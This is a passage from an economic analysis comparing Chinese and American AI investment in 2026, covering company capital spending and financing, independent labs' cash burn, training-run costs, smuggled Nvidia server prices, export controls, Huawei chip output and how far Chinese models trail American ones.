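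Forecasters disagree on how much Chinese companies will spend. Moody's expects the six biggest American spenders to invest nearly $1 trillion in 2027. That is about six times Moody's forecast for China and five times Rhodium Group's. Recent forecasts of Chinese spending have been too low. In late 2025, Goldman Sachs expected China's leading internet companies to invest a little over $70 billion in AI in 2026. Rhodium Group's figure is twice that, though it covers more companies.

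Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu's combined capital spending rose sharply in the spring, from 64.7 billion yuan ($9.7 billion) in the first quarter to about 143 billion yuan ($21 billion) in the second, based on their half-year total of 208 billion yuan ($31 billion). Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent $164.9 billion in the second quarter, nearly eight times as much.

Alibaba is spending much faster than it planned. In February 2025, it promised to invest 380 billion yuan ($57 billion) in cloud computing and AI over three years. By BOFIT's figures, its capex was 126 billion yuan ($19 billion) in the fiscal year to March 2026 and another 67.7 billion yuan ($10 billion) in the following quarter. That is about half the planned sum in five quarters, and at the latest pace Alibaba would spend the rest by spring 2027, about a year early. Some of its capex probably went to other businesses, so the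 true pace may be a little slower.

Chinese companies spend less on computing power than American ones partly because their data centers can earn less. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent computing power to customers worldwide. Chinese cloud companies get 90–95% of their revenue in China, according to Goldman Sachs. Price wars there have kept AI cheap, and few people pay for chatbots. Chinese companies also struggle to buy enough advanced chips.

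### How each side pays for it

Companies in both countries now spend nearly all the cash their businesses bring in. The figures below, all from Rhodium Group, cover Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle in the United States and Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu in China.

| | 2025 | Jan–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese free cash flow | 170 billion yuan ($25 billion) | −16 billion yuan (−$2.4 billion) |
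| American free cash flow | $191 billion | $14 billion |
| American net borrowing | $90 billion | $163 billion |

The three Chinese companies' operations brought in about 192 billion yuan ($29 billion) in the first half of 2026, enough to cover 92% of their capex. Without Tencent's 51 billion yuan of advance payments for AI, the three would have had 35 billion yuan ($5.2 billion) left over after capex.

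The American companies still had a small surplus when they borrowed $163 billion, mostly by selling long-term bonds, to fund future spending. Their net borrowing in six months was larger than China's total AI capex for 2026.

American lenders also finance chips that labs rent. Anthropic's $35 billion Big Sky deal was the first such deal. In October the chipmaker Broadcom announced another, worth $63 billion, and banks were preparing a $60 billion package for Anthropic and others, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic also has a $15 billion credit line and can draw up to $77 billion more in convertible notes from Amazon, Broadcom and Google.

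Chinese companies rely on bank loans and share sales. Alibaba's August share placement raised about $10.2 billion, more than four times the three companies' combined shortfall for the half-year. Investors had put 282 billion yuan ($42 billion) into shares of Chinese AI companies in 2026 by August 21, according to Bianews' *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元* (2026), another summary of Rhodium Group's study. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Moody's sees Chinese companies as more dependent on debt than American ones because they have less revenue and weaker finances. This is consistent with Rhodium Group's account if the debt is mostly bank loans.

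### Why Chinese AI companies sell few bonds

The simplest explanation is that bank loans are cheap and easy to get for the companies that do most of the building. A company that can borrow from a bank at about 2.8%, as Tencent did in 2025, gains little by selling bonds. Government policy also adds to the supply of loans. *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (China Banking News, 2025) describes State Council guidance from March 2025 that made lending for science and technology a priority for banks.

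China's big technology companies have also needed less outside money so far, because their combined shortfall of $2.4 billion in six months was small for their size and they had savings to draw on.

The independent labs would have trouble finding buyers for ordinary bonds. Banks and other cautious institutions hold most Chinese corporate bonds, and they favor state-owned companies with top credit ratings over labs that lose money and own few assets. Even Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, and its riskier debt yields about 8.5%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was more than 60 times that of Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

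Z.ai and MiniMax have sold convertible bonds, but demand for these also depends on the stock market. MiniMax's July bonds pay no interest, so buyers were counting on the shares to rise above the conversion price of HK$335. The shares are now far below that price, so a new issue on the same terms would be hard to sell. Rhodium Group warned in September that further expansion would probably depend on the stock market, and AI shares have fallen a long way since.

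### ByteDance

ByteDance plans to spend the most of any Chinese company, with up to $70 billion in capex according to Crowdfund Insider, although Forkast describes the figure as preliminary. If it spent all of that in 2026, ByteDance would account for about half of China's AI capex.

ByteDance is private and can't sell shares on a stock exchange as Alibaba did, so it borrowed $29.6 billion from banks, more than DeepSeek raised in its two funding rounds together. The interest rate starts at 0.68 percentage points above the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, a benchmark for dollar loans, according to Channel Insider's *ByteDance Secures $29.6B Loan to Support Global AI Expansion*. In 2024 ByteDance paid 0.85 points above the benchmark on a loan about a third as large. Banks offered more money than it wanted.

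ByteDance has also agreed to take capacity in several data centers that other companies are building in Southeast Asia, so part of the cost may never appear in its capital expenditure.

### What the labs spend

Z.ai and MiniMax are the only independent Chinese labs that publish accounts. The table compares their spending in the first half of 2026 with Anthropic's. The two Chinese labs' figures come from their respective announcements, both titled *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026).

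| $ millions, Jan–Jun 2026 | Z.ai | MiniMax | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 142 | 117 | 16,290 |
| Cost of serving customers | 105 | 96 | 2,380 |
| Research and development | 318 | 297 | at least 5,930 (compute only) |
| Adjusted profit or loss | −293 | −293 | about +1,600 |
| Cash and investments, end of June | 596 | 1,323 | 131,700 |

Adjusted results leave out share-based pay and some accounting charges, and each company calculates them differently. Anthropic's adjusted result is an estimate based on the adjusted operating margin of about 10% given in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

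Neither Chinese lab discloses how much of its research budget went to computing power, but subtracting total staff costs from that budget gives the minimum spent on everything else. MiniMax paid its employees $69 million in total. Even if they all worked on research, $228 million of the research budget, or 77%, went to other things. The same calculation for Z.ai gives $246 million, also 77%. MiniMax attributes the rise in its research budget mainly to cloud services for training.

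MiniMax spent more on research in the first half of 2026 than the $253 million it spent in all of 2025, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026). Z.ai's research budget grew by only a third compared with the first half of 2025.

Anthropic's spending on computing power has also sped up. Its compute and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, more than half of it in the third quarter.

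The labs also differ in how much revenue they earn from their computing power. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. For the Chinese labs, dividing revenue by the cost of serving customers plus non-staff research spending gives about $0.41 for Z.ai and $0.36 for MiniMax, roughly where Anthropic was in early 2025. Anthropic links its improvement to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, before it had the customers to fill it. A lab with little cash can't easily buy capacity that far ahead of demand.

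### How long the money lasts

Z.ai and MiniMax each had adjusted losses of about $49 million a month in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the cash they held at the end of June would have lasted 12 months at Z.ai and 27 at MiniMax.

Both companies used cash faster than that. In the half-year, MiniMax took in about $710 million from its listing and borrowed another $98 million, but its cash rose by only $273 million. It therefore used about $535 million, or $89 million a month. The same calculation gives about $88 million a month for Z.ai, though some of that may have gone into investments that Z.ai doesn't count as cash. Z.ai also bought a company for up to 361 million yuan ($54 million).

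Changes in MiniMax's balance sheet account for most of the difference between its loss and the cash it used. Its prepayments and similar items grew by $249 million, probably in part because it paid for cloud capacity in advance. It also bought about $75 million of property and equipment. The amount it owed suppliers tripled to $170 million, which offset part of this spending.

Both labs then raised much more money. MiniMax received about $2.0 billion after costs from its July share and bond sales, which brought its cash to about $3.4 billion. Its adjusted loss roughly doubled between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. If its cash use also doubles every year, it will spend about $0.8 billion in the second half of 2026, $1.1 billion in the first half of 2027 and $1.5 billion in the second half. The money would then run out at the end of 2027, or a few months earlier if MiniMax has to repay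 its $0.8 billion of convertible bonds.

Z.ai has more cash but has been spending it faster. It used about $1.4 billion of its July proceeds by mid-September. That is around $0.7 billion a month, eight times its first-half rate. After its September share and bond sales, it had about $7.6 billion. At that rate, the cash would last until about August 2027, a month before its $3.0 billion of convertible bonds fall due. Some of the $1.4 billion probably paid for capacity that Z.ai will use over a longer period, and its revenue is growing quickly, so the cash should last longer.

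Anthropic isn't running down its cash. Mowshowitz notes that its cash flow was $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion available, including its credit line, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its November listing then brought in $117.6 billion before fees.

The greater risk for Anthropic is the computing power it has promised to buy. Tom's Hardware estimates that its five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver everything, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. The SpaceX contract alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, nearly as much as MiniMax's cash after its July sales. Anthropic can leave that contract with 90 days' notice from early 2027, but it can't easily leave most of the others.

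### What a training run costs

Denain and Wu's method of costing final runs also works for a hypothetical one. Take a run of 10²⁶ operations, on chips that can each do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so assume they reach 40% of that speed:

10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours

At $2 an hour per chip, the run costs about $140 million. At Denain and Wu's range of rental prices, $1.50 to $3.00, it would cost $104 million to $208 million. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would finish the run in about a month, and a cluster of 20,000 would take nearly five months.

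A run of that size is large even by American standards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, that the company had trained most of this year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

Smaller models cost far less. Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheap and fast model, in August. Only 18 billion of its 320 billion parameters, or weights, are active for any given piece of text. Z.ai pre-trained it on about 30 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six for every active parameter and token:

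6 × 18 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations

By the same method, that takes about 2.3 million chip-hours and costs $4.5 million. This estimate leaves out post-training, but the cost is less than 2% of what Z.ai spent on research in the first half of the year.

The Chinese labs can therefore pay for a run of 10²⁶ operations. MiniMax's cash after its July sales would cover 24 such runs, Moonshot's July round would cover 25, and DeepSeek's October round would cover more than 100.

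### Everything around the run

Final runs are only a small part of what labs spend on research compute. Dividing the cost of a $140 million run by the shares that Denain and Wu estimated gives a rough research budget for each model of that size:

| Share of compute in final runs | Research compute per model |
|---|---|
| 22.6% (MiniMax) | $0.6 billion |
| 12.3% (Z.ai) | $1.1 billion |
| 9.6% (OpenAI) | $1.4 billion |

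In the first half of 2026, Z.ai and MiniMax each spent about $0.5 billion a year, at an annual rate, on research, excluding staff costs. At that rate, neither could have produced one such model a year with its usual mix of experiments and final runs. The money they raised in the summer would let them make one a year for a few years.

They could also skip some experiments by learning from other labs, but then they would depend on those labs to find the next improvement.

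The gap between the research budgets looks wider when they are converted into runs. The Chinese figures include all research spending except staff, so they slightly overstate spending on compute.

| Jan–Jun 2026 | Research compute | Equivalent in runs of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $5.93 billion | 42 |
| Z.ai | $0.25 billion | 1.8 |
| MiniMax | $0.23 billion | 1.6 |

The figure of 42 is rough, because Anthropic's spending includes its employees' use of Claude and Anthropic pays different prices for different chips. Even if the true number were half that, Anthropic could try many ideas at full scale and abandon the ones that fail. A single failed run would use up more than half of Z.ai's or MiniMax's six-month budget.

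Labs can save money by improving a model they already have. Z.ai released six versions of its main GLM model in about 11 months. The latest, GLM-5.3, has the same design and size as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai spent a month giving it much more post-training. In the company's own tests, it completed over 50% more coding tasks than GLM-5.2. But Z.ai wrote in its interim results that once it has pushed post-training to its limit, further progress will need a better base model, and it is already training a larger one.

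A run ten times as large, at 10²⁷ operations, would cost about $1.4 billion. If final runs used the same share of compute as at Z.ai, the research budget for that model would be about $11 billion, nearly three-quarters of DeepSeek's October round. That helps explain why Liang Wenfeng said DeepSeek couldn't afford to train the largest models, even while it was raising more money than any other Chinese lab.

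### Serving users

Popular models also cost more to run. Z.ai had $1.8 billion of annual recurring revenue in September. If its gross margin was still about 26%, serving those customers cost roughly $110 million a month, more than it spent serving customers in the entire first half of the year. Customers' payments more than cover the cost, but Z.ai has to secure the chips before it can sell the service.

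Z.ai has cut its cost per token by 80% since the start of the year, partly by moving token generation to a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips. But Z.ai and MiniMax still had far lower gross margins than Anthropic in the first half of the year.

Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic keeps 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, or 66 cents after also paying for marketing and fees to cloud companies that resell Claude. That left it about $10.8 billion for research and other costs in the first half of 2026. Z.ai and MiniMax together had $58 million left after the cost of serving customers, before paying for marketing, so they had to fund nearly all their research with investors' money and loans.

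## Is money or the supply of chips the tighter limit?

Chips are the tighter limit for China as a whole, but money is often the tighter limit for a single lab. Chinese companies' demand for advanced chips far exceeds what Huawei, licensed American sales and smugglers can supply, so when the companies raise more money, they mostly bid up the price. A lab that can pay the higher price can still find chips. In late November 2026, sellers in Shenzhen were asking about $3 million for a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, five to six times the American price.

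### The case for chips

In July 2024, Liang Wenfeng told a Chinese interviewer that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the ban on shipping advanced chips to China was. The newsletter ChinaTalk published a translation of the interview as *Deepseek: The Quiet Giant Leading China's AI Race*. Thanks to High-Flyer, DeepSeek then had a reserve of 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips, more than any other Chinese company outside the technology giants.

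Liang returned to the subject in May 2026, in a four-hour online meeting with investors in DeepSeek's first outside round. Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* quotes minutes in which Liang attributed every American lead, including those in talent and models, to computing power. DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. According to a Chinese transcript, Liang said he would buy every chip he could get at a reasonable price, would pay a premium, and worried only that he couldn't buy enough. Neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed that the minutes or the transcript are genuine.

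Tencent is better evidence, because it had plenty of cash. Rhodium Group found that Tencent's capital spending rose briefly at the end of 2024, then fell during 2025 because it struggled to get AI chips. Alibaba, which designs some of its own chips and has more access to data centers abroad, avoided the same decline. Both companies could afford more chips, so their spending differed mostly because of what they could buy.

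Chinese researchers gave similar warnings in January 2026, the week Z.ai and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company leapfrogging OpenAI and Anthropic at less than 20%. He said OpenAI devoted a massive amount of computing power to next-generation research, while his team used most of its supply just to meet delivery demands. Tom's Hardware reported similar comments from researchers at Tencent and Z.ai. Lin worked for one of the richest companies in China, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain his team's shortage of computing power.

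China has enough electricity for data centers, unlike America, where a shortage of it is the main obstacle. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group study by Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), estimates that by 2030 China will have enough spare power for data centers equivalent to 110 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment. That figure allows for Huawei's system needing 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's to do the same work.

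### The case for money

Rhodium Group concluded in September 2026 that a lack of financing, as well as the shortage of chips, limits Chinese spending on AI. Its figures for the big companies suggest that the financing limit became visible only once chips were easier to get. In 2025, when chips were scarce, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had plenty of free cash flow. In 2026, as the Chinese foundry SMIC made more chips and access to Nvidia's H200 appeared to be easing, the three companies spent more than analysts had expected. Their free cash flow turned negative within six months.

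Part of that extra spending paid for higher prices instead of more chips, so the figures overstate how much the shortage eased. Tencent's large AI prepayments in the second quarter also suggest that it worries about supply. But the companies have still spent the cash, and they now need outside money to keep expanding.

David Yu, a finance professor at New York University, argues more generally in *The AI Race Beyond Chips* (2026) that access to chips only allows a company to build capacity, and that financing contracts determine whether anyone builds it and who controls it.

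Liang's position had changed by 2026. He still put chips first in the May meeting, but he also named lower capital investment as a cause of the gap with America. He said the largest American models have about 800 billion active parameters, roughly ten times as many as the largest Chinese ones. DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model of that size even if it spent all of its first funding round on computing power.

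Besides chips, labs need money for post-training examples that skilled people write or check, which Liang said cost as much in China as in America. DeepSeek couldn't pay for as many as its American rivals, so half of its core researchers were preparing data themselves, according to Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*. Later in the meeting, though, he said the real bottleneck for this work was time, because Chinese labs had started only about six months earlier and couldn't expand much faster with more money.

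### Testing the two explanations

China shows signs of both limits. Labs have cash they can't spend and are paying more than world prices for chips, as we would expect if chips were the limit. But sellers also have chips that many buyers can't afford, which points to a shortage of money.

DeepSeek had more cash than it could spend. Liang told the investors that he would call it a superb result for the purchasing department if the company managed to spend 20 billion yuan ($3.0 billion) in 2026, less than half of the first round. Money in the bank earned about 2% a year, while a server bought at a fair price would earn back its cost in ten months, so any company would buy servers if it could find them. Liang's remark is more believable because founders rarely tell investors that they can't spend the money they are asking for.

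It is odd, then, that DeepSeek raised twice as much in the autumn. It reportedly enlarged the round partly because B300 servers had become more expensive. It may also have expected supply to improve, or wanted more cash before its planned listing.

ByteDance also seems to be limited more by chips than by money, since banks offered to lend it more than it wanted. Z.ai looks more limited by money. It went back to investors two months after its July share sale, and its fast spending suggests it had little trouble finding computing power. Its use of Chinese-made chips probably helped.

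Some companies can find chips but can't afford to buy them. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report from April 2026, found that the servers had become too expensive for some companies, which were looking at renting instead.

Idle data centers are weaker evidence about which limit is tighter. *China's AI Strategy* (Balavadze, 2026) describes the result of China's building rush as a glut. If money were the only limit, labs would presumably rent this capacity cheaply. But a large training run needs tens of thousands of fast chips with very fast links between them, which a lab can't get by combining small, scattered sites full of older chips. So China can have too many data centers and still have too few good chips.

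Turning away customers is another sign of a shortage. Moonshot reportedly limited new users after it released Kimi K3 in July because it didn't have enough computing capacity. If Moonshot makes a gross profit on each customer, as DeepSeek, Z.ai and MiniMax do, it had good reason to rent more chips, and it had just raised money to pay for them. When Anthropic ran short in the same quarter, it bought more capacity at short notice. Moonshot probably had much less capacity available to rent and much less money to bid for it.

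### What a chip costs in China

The United States bans the sale of the B300 to China, so buyers get it from smugglers and other unofficial sellers. The price in China was only slightly above the American price in late 2025 and has risen steeply since. The table combines the Reuters prices with those in two other articles. Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* relies on the Financial Times, and Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* relies on The Washington Post.

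| Server with eight B300 chips | Price in China | Price in the US | China ÷ US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan ($0.6m) | $0.5m | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1.0m) | $0.55m | 1.9 |
| Mid-2026 | over 8 million yuan ($1.2m) | $0.4m | 3.0 |
| Late November 2026 | $3.0m–3.4m | $0.5m–0.6m | 5–6 |

The last row is the least certain. It is based on quotes a reporter requested for single servers at an electronics market in Shenzhen, and a company buying hundreds might pay less. The earlier prices come from traders and industry sources, and prices rise so steeply between mid-2026 and November that the two sets may not be fully comparable.

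In July 2025, servers with eight of Nvidia's older B200 chips also sold in China for about 50% more than the American price, at 3 to 3.5 million yuan ($450,000 to $520,000), according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*.

Reuters' sources gave two main reasons for the rise in April. Chinese demand for computing power was growing quickly, and American prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro in March, which frightened off some suppliers. Uncertainty over the H200 also sent buyers to the B300. In May, the US Commerce Department added to the pressure by saying it would enforce license requirements when sellers supplied advanced chips to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

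The higher price explains how Liang could complain about both money and chips. He estimated that training a model with 800 billion active parameters would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, a version of the B300 sold in larger linked systems. As a rough guide, that many chips would fill 6,250 eight-chip servers. The table shows what those servers would cost and how many chips DeepSeek could buy with all 105.5 billion yuan ($15.7 billion) of its autumn round.

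| Server price | Cost of 50,000 chips | Chips DeepSeek's autumn round would buy |
|---|---|---|
| US, April 2026 | $3.4 billion | 229,000 |
| China, late 2025 | $3.7 billion | 211,000 |
| China, April 2026 | $6.5 billion | 121,000 |
| China, mid-2026 | $7.5 billion | 106,000 |
| China, November 2026 ($3.0m) | $19 billion | 42,000 |

At the mid-2026 price, the chips cost 50 billion yuan, almost exactly what DeepSeek raised in its first round. Buying them would have left nothing for research, buildings or networking, so Liang was right that DeepSeek couldn't afford such a model. At American prices, the same chips would have cost less than half of the first round. By November, even the much larger autumn round wouldn't have covered them.

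These costs are rough because linked GB300 systems are priced differently from eight-chip servers. Nobody knows whether unofficial sellers could supply 6,250 servers at any price.

### What a training run costs at Chinese prices

The previous section put the cost of a run of 10²⁶ operations at about $140 million, using American rental prices for an older chip. A B300 can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format that labs commonly use for training. At 40% of full speed, the run takes

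10²⁶ ÷ (2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 28 million chip-hours

Liang told investors that Nvidia's chips last about five years. A server with eight chips therefore provides about 350,000 chip-hours over its life, and the run uses up the equivalent of 79 servers' full lives. Those servers cost $44 million at the American price. At the Chinese price, they cost $83 million in April and $238 million in November.

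The $140 million estimate also covers electricity, buildings and the owner's profit. Adding only the extra cost of Chinese hardware raises it to about $180 million at April's price and about $330 million at November's. That is more than Z.ai or MiniMax spent on all their research compute in the first half of 2026.

Renting was a better deal in the spring. Reuters reported that a B300 server cost up to 190,000 yuan ($28,000) a month on a one-year contract in April, or about $4.90 per chip-hour. The whole run would have cost about $135 million at that rate, close to the original estimate. Three years of rent added up to the price of the server, so owners were charging much less than the machines' resale value might suggest. Newer chips should make a run cheaper, but the shortage in China had canceled out that saving.

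### Why more money doesn't bring in many more chips

Suppose smugglers can bring 1,000 servers a month into China and the labs have $1 billion a month to spend on them. The price will settle near $1 million per server. If the labs raise enough money to spend twice as much, the price will move toward $2 million, and they will still get 1,000 servers. A higher price may tempt more smugglers, but it also attracts more attention from prosecutors.

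A single lab in this market has good reason to raise money. If DeepSeek doubles its budget while its rivals don't, it gets more of the 1,000 servers and they get fewer, but the country's total computing power barely changes. This competition may partly explain why the price of a B300 server at least doubled in 2026, when the leading independent labs raised far more money than in 2025. The crackdown on smuggling happened at the same time, so the effect of the money alone is hard to measure.

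Liang thinks the number of Chinese labs makes the problem worse. He told investors that the US has perhaps three companies building leading models, while in China many companies do the same work and each gets fewer resources. He expects three or four to remain in the end. Each would then have more chips, even if the total supply and the total budget stayed the same.

Independent labs also tend to get fewer chips from official suppliers than big internet companies do, and have to find the rest elsewhere at higher prices. Huawei offered DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips in 2026, while Liang said the big internet companies were getting more than 100,000. He attributed this to their greater demand and the high price of the chips.

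### Licensed Nvidia chips

Nvidia's H200 is the most powerful chip that the US government has allowed Chinese companies to buy. President Trump approved sales in December 2025, and the Commerce Department began reviewing export applications case by case the following month. Sales to China can't exceed half of what Nvidia sells to American customers for use in the US, and the government charges a 25% tariff on chips that pass through the country on their way to China.

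The first H200 chips reached mainland China only in August 2026, because Beijing also has to approve each purchase. *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments* (Goel) reports that ByteDance and Tencent got about 10,000 each. Their American licenses allowed them up to 100,000 each, but *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most must stay outside the mainland. Beijing, which wants to protect Chinese chipmakers' sales, suggested that companies use the chips in Hong Kong, but Hong Kong has too little power and data center space for large numbers of them.

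Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on October 25, then stopped shipping them. It hasn't explained why. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*.

The main obstacle to these sales was Beijing's import policy, which is hard to classify as a limit of either money or supply. Nvidia had made the chips, Washington had agreed to the sales, and several of the approved buyers were rich. By lifting the policy, Beijing could add a large amount of computing power almost at once. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, the older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a yardstick, so the 600,000 chips equal roughly two-thirds of the computing power Huawei will produce in all of 2026.

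Chinese labs increasingly use Chinese chips to answer users, but most still rely on Nvidia chips to train new models, so Beijing has allowed some imports.

### Huawei

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia will make, but most are far less powerful. Together, Huawei's chips will have as much computing power as 880,000 H100s, which is less than 4% of the 23 million H100s' worth that Nvidia will make. The top of Epoch AI's range is 6%.

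Memory limits Huawei's production more than processors do. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked to supply data fast enough to keep the processor working. American rules ban its sale to China, and Huawei has been using up a stockpile of foreign HBM, along with some smuggled supplies. It built about half of its 2026 chips with slower memory that suits only part of the work of answering users. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

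Chinese companies have enough money to buy many more Ascend chips than Huawei can make. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for the best version, the Ascend 950DT. Even if all 1.5 million chips cost that much, the total would be $30 billion, a little over a fifth of Rhodium Group's forecast for Chinese AI capital spending this year.

DeepSeek's case is similar. Liang said four Ascend 950s could replace one GB300, so the model he described would need 200,000 Ascend 950s. At $20,000 each, they would cost $4.0 billion, about half of DeepSeek's first funding round. That is well below the price of the equivalent smuggled Nvidia chips, but Huawei had offered only 8% of the Ascend 950s needed. Liang said this allocation was big enough to train DeepSeek's current generation of models but not the next.

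The Ascend chips would also be more expensive to use than their price suggests. Liang expected them to last three years at most, compared with five for Nvidia's, because their power use would soon make them not worth running. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 offers more than three times the arithmetic speed per dollar of the Ascend 950DT at American prices, though the two offer about the same memory speed per dollar.

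Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the biggest AI data centers in China, where energy is abundant. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the site has only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world.

Money can increase the supply of chips over several years. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, listed in July 2026 and plans to use the funds to expand. Goujon and colleagues calculate that SMIC could make enough processors for 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027 on pessimistic assumptions and more than 6 million on optimistic ones, but China's supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would limit how many Huawei could finish. CXMT aims to start mass production of a more advanced type of HBM in 2026 but has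 not yet shown that it can. Liang expects production to remain a bottleneck through 2028 but doubts that it will still be one in five years.

Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which could slow Chinese chip production by pressing the Netherlands and Japan to stop their companies from servicing advanced chipmaking machines in China. Chinese factories depend on those machines, which would gradually break down without spare parts and maintenance.

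### Renting chips abroad

Chinese labs can avoid both high Chinese prices and Beijing's import limits by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. For example, the owner of a data center in Southeast Asia can buy chips from Nvidia at normal prices and sell computing power to a Chinese customer over the internet. A lab that rents this way gets far more for its money than one that buys smuggled servers, and ByteDance gets part of its computing power this way.

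The US has started to restrict this option. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a license for advanced AI chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The effect will depend on how many licenses the Commerce Department grants and how well it can trace the final customers.

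If it refuses most of them, more Chinese money will go toward the chips already in the country, and the prices of smuggled servers and domestic rentals will probably rise again. ByteDance and Alibaba could outbid most rivals, so the independent labs would suffer most. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

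## Has having less money slowed Chinese models?

Having less money has probably slowed Chinese labs by months, not years. American AI companies raised 23 times as much private money as Chinese ones in 2025, yet the best Chinese models do about as well as the best public American models did three to seven months earlier. Chinese labs have stayed this close by training efficiently, reusing published methods and learning from American models' answers. These shortcuts suit a lab that is trying to catch up, and some are getting harder to use.

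### How far behind are they?

Most studies compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, which users reach only through the developer's service. This roughly compares China with the United States, because Chinese labs make most of the strongest open-weight models, though it leaves out Alibaba's best models, which are closed.

The most recent estimate is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) by Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher. For each open-weight model, he looked up when a public closed model had first matched its score on an index of general ability. As of December 3, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model comes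 out. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026), so the lag for paying customers was 52 days.

This method shows when American labs reached Moonshot's current level, but it doesn't predict how long Moonshot will need to reach the current leader, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

Other general measures give slightly longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on its own index, which combines many tests. In September, Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and a campaigner for open models, estimated a lag of 4.4 months based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

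Chinese models are further behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI found in October that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a gap of four to seven months for two earlier models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

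| | Date | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

Stanford's 2026 AI Index measured the gap in scores instead of time, and put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March. Lee adds that models from both countries led some of the rankings. The previous year's edition took its figure from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. If the 2026 figure uses the same scale, on which top models score about 1,500, 2.7% is about 40 points, and people prefer the leading model's answer about 56% of the time. Votes on short answers are a poor measure of how well models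 do the long, difficult tasks that companies pay the most for.

### What the measurements miss

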